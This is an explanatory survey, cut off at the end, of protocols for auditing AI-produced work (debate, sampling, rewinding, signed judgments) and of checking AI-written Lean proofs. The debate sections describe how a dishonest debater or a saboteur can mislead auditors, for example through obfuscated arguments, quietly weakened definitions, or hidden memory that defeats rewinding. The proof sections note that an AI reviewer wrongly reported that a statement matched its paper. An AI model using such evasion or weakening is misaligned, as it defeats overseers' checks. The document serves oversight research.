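In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that something like this is possible for an enormous range of claims. Their probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem covers every claim whose proof a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The author can rewrite any such proof so that the auditor reads only a fixed number of its bits, at random positions, however long it is. A correct rewritten proof always passes. If the claim is false, anything the author writes will fail at least half the time, so 20 independent checks miss a false claim less than once in a million. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note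 in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that reading three random bits is enough for a useful check.

The rewritten proof is longer than the original. The theorem guarantees only that its length is at most a fixed power of the original length, though later constructions reduce this to the original length times a power of its logarithm. The author also has to start from a complete proof in a formal language, because the encoding turns each step into an equation.

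For a proof in Lean, the theorem's encoding would only save an auditor computer time, because the kernel can already check every step. Somebody would still have to read the formal statement.

### Judgments that nobody can encode

A research report also contains steps such as "we left this study out because its method was flawed". A person can agree or disagree with that step, but no formula gives the answer. The polynomial check needs a formula because it tests the doubling rule at points such as x = 612,407, which correspond to no step in the list. If a report considers 1,000 studies, there is no 612,407th study for a reviewer to assess.

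Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an oracle, meaning a function that people can query but cannot look inside. It can stand for human judgment, a laboratory experiment or a web search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for calculations that use an arbitrary oracle.

Suppose a report claims that none of 1,000 studies has a serious flaw. This claim rests on 1,000 separate judgments, and no equation links one to another. If exactly one is wrong, the auditor can find it only by asking people about that study, whatever the author writes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general version of this in 2025, showing that no protocol in which an auditor questions a single author can be efficient for every calculation that uses an oracle.

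Researchers have found several ways around this limit, and each relies on an extra assumption. Some use a second AI model, and others require that the conclusion not depend on any single judgment.

### Debate over a full record

In a debate, one AI model defends a piece of work and another attacks it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this as a safety method in 2018, but their analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a "doubly-efficient" debate, in which an honest debater needs to do little more work than the task takes and the auditor does far less.

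Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The defender searches for studies, decides which to exclude, runs the statistics, and writes down every step with the evidence for it. The critic goes through the whole record and either accepts it or names one step as wrong. The auditor then has people judge only that step, and their answer decides the debate.

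This relies on cross-examination, in which the auditor questions separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. The auditor could do this by querying the same model without the earlier conversation. A copy that hasn't been shown which step is in dispute can't tailor its answers to the dispute. The auditor can also look up single entries in the record without reading the rest.

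If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of judgments stays the same however long the record is. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A random sample would probably miss a single error, but the critic can show the auditor where it is.

In reality people disagree, so the defender instead states a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a rater would call a particular study flawed. If the critic objects, raters vote on that study, and the defender loses if the result is too far from 3/4. The allowed gap depends on how much small errors in these probabilities can affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K, such that if no probability is off by more than δ, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by less than K × δ. The number of ratings needed grows with K² and doesn't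 depend on the length of the record unless K does. The honest side then wins at least 3/5 of the time, and repeating the debate raises that rate.

A constant number of ratings can still be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol allows the defender's probability to be off by at most 1/600, and confirming this takes about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step. Anyone using the method would have to accept a much looser tolerance and a weaker guarantee. The researchers also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

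The guarantee also holds only if people could have checked the full record given enough time, and if the debaters can accurately predict human judgments. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. If the defender and critic are copies of one model, they may well miss the same errors, or both may act to get the work accepted.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

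Writing out every step may take too long. In a recursive debate, the defender gives only a few sub-claims that together support the conclusion. The critic disputes one, the defender breaks it down further, and they repeat this until the question is small enough for a person to settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate between a critic and a defender might work for a large code change. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which calls a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number in moments, without understanding the rest of the code.

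In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described a weakness in this method called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest defender can break a false claim into sub-claims so that everyone knows one of them is false but nobody can tell which.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and the defender claims that it is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To pick the right range, the critic would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If the critic guesses a range without a factor, the defender's claim about that range is true, so the defender wins.

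An honest argument can look the same as an obfuscated one, so an auditor can't reject every argument in which the critic fails to find a flaw. Obfuscated arguments also arise outside number theory, and they arose on their own in the debate experiments that Barnes reported. Doubly-efficient debate avoids them only because the defender has to write everything out.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

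Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by changing the critic's task. In prover-estimator debate, the critic becomes an estimator, who only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The defender then chooses a sub-claim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and breaks it down in turn. A human judges the last sub-claim. The defender scores points for correctly saying which way an estimate is wrong, and more points when the error is larger.

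Suppose exactly one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true but rates the main claim, which needs all 100, as false. Whichever sub-claim the defender picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The defender therefore earns almost nothing and no longer benefits from a flaw that nobody can find.

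For a true claim to win, the defender must be able to answer every sub-claim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion follows from a majority vote of studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps to hold, ρ is 1,000.

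Each debate takes one human judgment, but the method trains models, which takes many debates. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, the defender answers nearly all questions correctly. This guarantee is an average over questions, so any single answer may still be wrong. The defender loses if it can't find a stable argument for a true claim, so the method rejects some correct work, but an honest estimator can still beat false claims that rest on unstable arguments.

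There are two practical difficulties. First, an honest defender's guaranteed average score is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096 of a point, and a single final round can be worth up to a full point, so the signal may be hard to detect. Second, the bound on the estimator's computing work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is about a billion for 10 sub-claims, which is a problem because stable arguments tend to draw on many pieces of evidence.

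The main theorem had an error in an earlier preprint because of how the preprint defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. Someone who checked only the later steps of the proof could have missed it.

### Letting the critic reject fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Their example is a social science paper, written by an AI agent, that relies on a statistical assumption. The auditor will accept the assumption if a majority of published studies support it, and the agent says that two-thirds do.

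If the assumption in fact lacks majority support, the agent must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the studies as supporting it. These make up at least a quarter of the studies that the agent listed as supportive (1/6 divided by 2/3), so if the critic picks one of those listed at random, it has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misrepresented one.

But suppose the agent says 50 of 99 studies support the assumption. If even one of those 50 didn't, there would be no majority, so the critic would have to check them all. Under the new protocol, the agent instead loses if the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway when every step relies on imprecise human judgment.

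For other kinds of argument, the critic solves an optimization problem to decide how often to pick each sub-claim. This gives at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one at each level, or 1/ρ^d over d levels. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one when the conclusion is false. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, give a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion.

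Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the auditor can only query human judgment as an oracle, because the number of queries must then grow at least in proportion to ρ^d.

### One author and a sample of judgments

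Chen and colleagues use no critic. They require the work to be robust, meaning that its conclusion stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The auditor must also have a fixed description of the procedure that leads from those judgments to the conclusion.

In the most efficient version for robust work, the AI author runs the whole procedure and records every question it put to the oracle and each answer. It sends the auditor a short hash that commits it to this record, and a cryptographic proof that the procedure reaches the stated conclusion given the recorded answers. Encodings like those behind the PCP theorem work for this proof because it involves no judgment. The auditor then picks 2/ε entries from the record at random, has the author reveal them, and puts the same questions to people.

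The procedure gives the right result if at most a share ε of the recorded answers are wrong, so if the conclusion is wrong, more than that share must be wrong. The chance that 2/ε random checks miss every wrong answer is then at most about 13%. If ε is 5%, a person has to judge 40 answers, whether the record contains a thousand or a million, and judging 60 would reduce the chance of a miss to about 5%.

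This is ordinary random sampling, applied where a few bad judgments can't produce a wrong conclusion. The encoding covers the remaining steps, where a single error could still make the conclusion wrong.

The cryptography protects only against authors with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions without cryptography that protect against authors with unlimited computing power, but these need more judgments if later questions depend on earlier answers. Another of their protocols needs just one query and no robustness, but it works only if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. A database can be converted into that form, but human judgment can't, because someone would have to judge items that don't exist, such as the 612,407th study in a set of 1,000.

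### Rewinding the author

An auditor who runs the AI author on their own machine can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state, and ask another, which is impossible with a human author. The model then answers each question with no memory of the others. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this rewinding to replace the cryptographic commitment.

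The model computes an encoded record of all its steps and judgments but doesn't send it. Before reading each symbol of the record, the auditor restores the model to the moment when it had just fixed the record. A dishonest model therefore can't adapt its answers to earlier questions, so it does no better than if it had written the record down in advance. The auditor uses the symbols to check the encoding and recover some randomly chosen judgments, then compares those judgments with the oracle's.

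The work must again be robust, and the number of judgments grows with 1/ε. A wrong conclusion passes one run at most a third of the time, and the auditor can reduce this chance as far as they like by repeating the run. The result needs no cryptographic assumptions, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere the auditor doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write files or send messages would have to work in isolation, or the auditor would have to restore its whole environment along with the model.

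Guan and colleagues built a working version and tested it on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that received only six pixels of an image at a time and named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. The calculation ran the classifier on many six-pixel views and reported whether a majority of its answers matched a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million.

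At every size, the auditor needed 74 to 80 oracle queries (the median over the images tested) to bring the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. The number hardly changed because the robustness stayed around 0.3. If a wrong conclusion requires more than 30% of the answers to be wrong, 80 random checks will almost certainly expose it.

The savings in computing time were less impressive. Below about 7 million views, the auditor would have finished sooner by doing the calculation directly. At 67 million, checking took 12% as long as the direct calculation, but the author needed about 60 times as long. These ratios may understate the method's practical value, because each oracle query was a quick table lookup. If each query required a slow, expensive human judgment, the number of queries would matter far more.

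As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, this test didn't really need the protocol. An auditor could estimate a majority vote by sampling about 80 views, with no help from the author. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the calculation processes the answers further, and neither was the case in this experiment. They also chose 50 images for which the vote was already fairly robust.

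A second test, with no oracle, compared rewinding with Flock, an advanced cryptographic proof system. On the same kind of calculation, the author took roughly half as long with rewinding as with Flock.

### Signed judgments

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, suggest another way around the limit on oracles. Whoever provides a judgment also signs it digitally, as a laboratory might sign its test results. The author can then prove that genuine signed judgments lead to the conclusion, so the auditor doesn't have to ask anyone again, even if the conclusion depends on every judgment.

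The auditor has to trust the signer. The method also saves none of the original human effort, because every judgment must come from the real source while the work is under way. It suits work that already depends on laboratory tests or expert opinions, but not work where an AI agent makes thousands of judgments itself because no person has time to make them.

The table compares the methods. In the rows for debate, "honest" also means able to do what the protocol requires.

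| Method | Main assumptions | Human judgments in the audit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | One honest debater; a full record that people could check | A fixed number, or one that grows with K² if people disagree | The honest side always wins, or wins at least 3/5 of the time if people disagree |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument whose sub-claims the defender can answer | One per debate, over many debates | Nearly all answers are correct after successful training |
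| Debate with a sensitivity objection | A stable argument; one honest debater | In proportion to ρ^d | The honest side almost always wins, on every question |
| Single author with cryptography | Robust work; a fixed procedure; limited computing power | 2/ε | About 13% of wrong conclusions pass at most |
| Rewinding | Robust work; a fixed procedure; no memory outside the auditor's control | In proportion to 1/ε | At most a third of wrong conclusions pass one run |
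| Signed judgments | A trusted signer; secure cryptography | None beyond those in the original work | Almost no wrong conclusions pass |

### How well real work fits the assumptions

Mathematical proofs are not robust. If a proof needs all of its 10,000 steps, ε is below 1/10,000 and the formula for the single-author protocol gives more than 20,000 checks. The auditor would do better to read everything or use a proof assistant. Code has the same problem in its critical steps, where debate over a full record looks more promising than the protocols that need robustness, provided the critic can find the flaw.

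A research report can be robust in some parts and fragile in others. Suppose it combines 200 studies by majority vote and says that 140 of them show an effect. The majority can be wrong only if at least 40 of the 200 judgments are wrong, in which case 14 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error. But the same report may rest on one earlier judgment, for example that the exam scores in these studies really measure learning. If that is wrong, the conclusion fails even if all 200 later judgments are correct. An auditor could check every judgment of this kind and sample the rest.

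Chen and colleagues suggest making work more robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps when a conclusion depends on only a few judgments, but not when it depends on every one of 1,000. If 101 people answer each question, changing 51 of the 101,000 answers could still reverse one judgment and with it the conclusion. That is about 0.05% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person answers each question. Such a conclusion would need separate lines of evidence, so that it survives if one of them fails. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

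The protocols also differ in how much the auditor must do at the start. The single-author protocol and rewinding both require somebody to write down the exact procedure that turns judgments into a conclusion. A meta-analysis with a plan fixed in advance nearly meets this requirement, but an open-ended project, in which an AI agent decides what to investigate as it goes, does not. Debate can handle such a project more easily because the defender breaks down its claims during the debate.

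Most of this theory treats human judgment as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a serious problem for methods that reduce a long argument to one small question, because a person may need the surrounding context to answer it.

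Some evidence supports debate itself. Zhang and colleagues report that in experiments with human and AI judges, judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers than when a single model argued for one answer that was wrong half the time. They also ran simulations of their own in which one AI model questioned another on difficult science and general knowledge questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, they told a model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defenses. No humans took part in the simulations or the further tests, so the results don't show how reliably a person would carry out the same checks.

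## OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers and the reading of formal statements

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all written by an internal AI model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by October 10. Those are only the errors found in four days, and an error in one paper can affect others that rely on it. For example, OpenAI's 62-page paper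 on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers relies on two other papers from the same release.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. About 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations, according to the OpenAI notes cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). For those results, Lean's kernel would reject a sign error in the formal proof. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, so somebody still has to read the statement.

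### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, published four questions for anyone judging such code. They ask whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles (Lean can process all of it without an error), whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Buzzard noted that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four, but he had no reason to think that any of them would fail.

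Compiling a long proof can be hard. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because AI-written code could in theory delete files, Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, but quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

The auditor also needs the right version of Lean. *Studying proof data with proof theory* describes moving several collections of proofs to a common version, which eliminated 20% of the theorems about sphere packing and 222 of the 4,898 theorems in a project written by humans. A proof that fails to compile on the auditor's machine may therefore still be sound.

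Lean code can compile without proving its statement. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an unfinished project on arithmetic progressions. The Lean version of one lemma matches the original, but an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The gap shows up in Lean's list of the axioms the lemma uses.

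An author can also change the theorem without saying so. On a Lean discussion forum, Rute (2025) passed on a suggestion to keep each open problem in its own file. Anyone could then paste in a claimed solution and check whether it compiles, alters the statement or adds axioms.

Kernel bugs are rarer, and independent kernels make them harder to exploit. *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), a release note, warns that a malicious program could have used the July 2026 bug to prove any theorem, even if the auditor used a tool that compares the proof with a trusted statement. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that such a flaw, or a subtly wrong statement, will soon fool experts. For the bettors to win, an AI-written proof of a significant result must get at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers before anyone finds the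 flaw.

### Statements that are false and statements that are too weak

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how a proof can expose a bad statement. The statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Excluding only the case a = b = c = 0 would not be enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement must require a and b to be positive.

Lean compiles the faulty statement without complaint, but no proof of it will compile.

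The opposite mistake is harder to notice. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of wrongly translating "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" into Lean as "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd." No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuous, meaning its conditions never hold, and Lean accepts a one-line proof.

In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a subtler case in a project on statistical learning. The theorem concerns a sequence of random quantities, such as a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. In the original mathematics, the gambler learns each result after placing the bet, and the average result, given everything known beforehand, is zero. The Lean version required the gambler to know each result beforehand. A result that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only bets in which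 nobody wins or loses anything. The developers later fixed the Lean version.

The order of words such as "every" and "some" matters too. In the project on arithmetic progressions, Venturim and colleagues found a theorem that has a single constant c for every set of numbers in the paper, but lets c depend on the set in the Lean version. Similarly, "some height exceeds everyone's" is a stronger claim than "for each person there is some greater height", which would be true even if people could be arbitrarily tall.

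*Paper2Lean* (2026) indicates how often this happens when AI agents do the translating. The agents turned 20 papers on optimization into 494 Lean files that compile and contain no "sorry". Reviewers compared 494 declarations (named items such as definitions and theorems) with the papers and judged 473 of them faithful. The other 21 are 4% of the total, or about one per paper, so a mathematician who trusted a paper because its Lean code compiled would have had a fair chance of relying on a mistranslated declaration. The project's developers repaired all 21.

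### Lean code that leaves out part of the theorem

Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published the collection while some formalizations were still incomplete.

In Paper 194, one of these, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns rings, which are systems of objects that can be added and multiplied, and a whole number called the multiplicity that measures how irregular a ring is. It predicts that when one ring extends another in a certain well-behaved way, the multiplicity doesn't go down. The paper claims to prove this without restricting the dimension or the type of ring arithmetic. But the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary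 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive result in itself, but the kernel has not checked the proof of the full conjecture.

Another mathematician, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveys 38 groups of OpenAI papers and labels 19 of them as having a formalized main claim, but warns that the label doesn't mean full coverage. In one of the 19, the inspected Lean theorem is about the Riemann zeta function, but the paper also makes a claim about a large family of related functions.

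A single condition missing from the code is harder to notice. One OpenAI paper proves that some two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, has a certain combination of properties. The Lean theorem states that a complex with these properties exists, but allows it to have more than two dimensions. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that this result is weaker.

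*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows what a reader has to check to confirm the omission. The theorem is a single line that refers to a definition called MainStatement. That definition contains no condition on the dimension, but the definition of a finite complex could, so the reader has to open that too. It contains a number n, which a hurried reader could mistake for the dimension, but n is only the number of corners. Another definition mentions triangles, but it only restricts how a path may move across the shape.

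OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed this theorem with access to the whole project and reported that the Lean statement matched the paper. It had concentrated on details of the proof and overlooked the missing condition.

Shen and colleagues built a tool that collects only the declarations that give a theorem its meaning. It starts from the statement, follows each definition to the definitions it uses, leaves out all proofs and stops at Mathlib. For the theorem about complexes, it selected 24 of 4,550 declarations. They used the tool with an AI reviewer to check 201 main results from 173 OpenAI projects, which seems to be the most systematic check of the release so far. But they mostly compared the theorems with descriptions in OpenAI's own Lean comments. If a comment and its theorem both leave out the same condition, the comparison will not reveal the omission. People still need to check the AI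 reviewer's findings.

Even with the right declarations in front of them, AI reviewers make many mistakes. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 other Lean projects, and 110 of the statements didn't match their sources. The best of six models judged 82.7% correctly, while always answering "no match" would score 56%. The true score could be somewhat different, because GPT-6 Astra supplied the reference answers and a person decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain. The share of bad statements is also much higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers searched the projects' histories for errors.

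Venturim and colleagues found that models can make different kinds of mistakes. On 98 items from three papers, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were each correct about 92% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never described an item as fully formalized when it wasn't, but recognized only about half of the items that were. Gemini recognized 86% of them, but 18% of its "formalized" verdicts were wrong. These two figures rest on only seven fully formalized items. For an audit, GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are safer because they lead to extra reading rather than misplaced trust.

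Their system also uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to check whether a theorem is proved. The software follows the dependencies and looks for "sorry", and the model is never given the result. The model can therefore be wrong about what a theorem means, but its mistakes can't cause an unproved theorem to be counted as proved.

### How much there is to read

The amount of reading depends mainly on how much of the statement Mathlib already covers.

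| Formal statement | What the auditor has to read | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | 9 lines, using Mathlib's definition of the function | Leech and colleagues |
| A typical main result from OpenAI (the median) | The statement and 17 other declarations | Shen and colleagues |
| The main theorem of a project on Brownian motion | 14 declarations, selected from 227 | Qiu and colleagues |
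| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library of over 250,000 lines | Xena |
| The Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines | Xena |

OpenAI's written proof of the zeta theorem is 199 pages long, but an auditor who trusts Mathlib only has to check the nine lines of the formal statement. A statement can be this short when the library already has the definitions it needs.

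The Hodge conjecture is a famous open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Its formal statement is long because Mathlib lacks some of the concepts it needs, such as the cycle class map, which connects pieces of a shape to more abstract data about it. Anyone formalizing the conjecture has to define these concepts before stating it.

The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, based on an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 900 other files. Most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib, so Tau Ceti has to define them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked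 those definitions carefully.

At one minute per line (an invented pace), an expert working full-time would need about two years to read the 250,000 lines. Reading only the 5,600 lines of definitions would still take about 93 hours, or more than two weeks.

### A proof as evidence for its definitions

Buzzard argues that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a good argument for ruling out many kinds of error. If a typing mistake in the definition of one sporadic group had produced some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and nobody could have proved it unless the kernel has a bug.

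The argument fails if the error makes the theorem easier to prove. The list would be trivially complete if one entry were defined so loosely that every finite group fitted it, or if "simple" were defined so strictly that no group satisfied it. A proof therefore rules out definitions that make the statement false, but not ones that make it too weak.

The effect of omitting a condition depends on the form of the theorem. If a theorem is about all objects of some kind, omitting a condition makes it stronger and often false, as with Fermat's Last Theorem without the requirement that the numbers be positive. If a theorem says that something exists, omitting a condition makes it weaker, as with the simplicial complex, and the proof still works. An auditor with little time should therefore look hardest for extra conditions in theorems about all objects and for missing conditions in theorems about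 existence.

The strength of this evidence also depends on who wrote the definitions. An honest mistake in a definition will sometimes make the theorem false, and the attempt to prove it will then expose the mistake. A saboteur would choose a definition that leaves the theorem true but too weak. An AI system that may edit the definitions while searching for a proof could also weaken the theorem without intending sabotage, because weaker theorems are easier to prove. The evidence is therefore better if someone finalizes the statement and its definitions before the search begins.

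The formalization of the Hodge conjecture contains only the statement, so it has no proof to support it. An auditor could still test its definitions on simpler cases. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI auditor that was told it might check special cases of definitions and try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems. For the Hodge conjecture, a natural test would be to prove the case that Solomon Lefschetz settled in 1924. If the formal version of that case were false, at least one definition would be wrong.

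### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof beside it may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues argue this using OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), on September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof in which the flow blows up under a smooth external force. Its AI agents worked for 88 hours on the mathematics and another 17 on the Lean version.

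Bastounis and colleagues first illustrate the problem using the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, in which they factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0, this product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, so the Lean proof did not confirm their original argument.

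They then found two places where OpenAI's Lean code departs from its paper. One is an estimate that bounds a function and its first m derivatives. The paper's version uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers. The terms shrink roughly as the inverse third power of the pair's size in the paper, and as the inverse fourth power in Lean. Both sums are finite, but the faster shrinkage requires one more derivative.

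The other is a bound on the effect of pressure far from the center of the flow. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's version doesn't, and it is proved in a substantially different way. Neither version follows easily from the other.

These differences don't undermine the theorem. The functions in the estimate have infinitely many derivatives, so using one more is harmless, and the Lean proof reaches the final result in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, which therefore needs the same peer review as any other paper. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't imply that the code follows each step of the written proofs.

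Such differences arise naturally because the AI revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing tests whether the proof still follows the written argument. If the written proof contains an error that can't be repaired, the AI can only succeed by finding a different proof.

Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, since somebody would then have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. An auditor can't use this worst-case result to estimate how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers. The two Navier–Stokes examples don't show how often this happens either, because the researchers found them by looking for mismatches.

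How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know that a flow can blow up can rely on the Lean proof. But another mathematician might want to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives, which the kernel has never checked. Many readers also want to understand why a theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts that a Lean certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for a mathematician's own attempts to doubt an argument and find its weak points.

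Authors can at least be open about the difference. The supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a paper on a related problem, explains that its Lean proof does not check the written proof, but follows it at some steps and differs at others.

### Documents designed for auditing statements

Authors can also make the auditor's reading easier. *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, provides an audit document for a cryptographic protocol that lets one party prove a claim to another without revealing the secret data behind it. Claude wrote most of the Lean code under human supervision. In the document, the authors warn that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the paper, so people have to check this themselves.

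The document lists the paper's main definitions and theorems in order, without the proofs. Clicking an item opens its Lean version alongside, and pointing at a name in the Lean code shows its definition. Labels distinguish definitions, theorems and assumptions, which is important because Lean's list of axioms doesn't include assumptions that the author has written into a theorem as conditions. The document also gives the commands for compiling the proofs and checking for added axioms.

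Much of the document deals with how the Lean code describes a cheater. In the protocol, the verifier sends random challenges and the other party responds. The Lean code represents each response as a function of the challenges the cheater has already seen. If one of these functions omitted a challenge, the theorem would cover only cheaters who choose that response without knowing the challenge. The proof would still compile, but the protocol might be insecure against real attackers. Dalal and colleagues explain how to read these functions so an auditor can compare them with the order of events in the paper.

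*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a similar layout for people checking a formalization of their own paper. The system lists the conditions in each theorem's Lean version next to the theorem and links each one to the matching assumption in the paper. It marks any condition that the paper leaves implicit, which helps the author spot conditions that don't belong. In one example, the Lean code is about 26,000 lines long, but the author can confirm a theorem one condition at a time without reading the proofs.

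## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the count of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

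Nobody could referee the proof in the usual way, because it came without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. Alpöge released only Lean code, in 175,187 files called modules. They contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the length at 17.4 million lines. Reading them at one line per second, forty hours a week, would take more than two years.

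The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC the next day, about 21 hours after Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, finished compiling it.

### What people read

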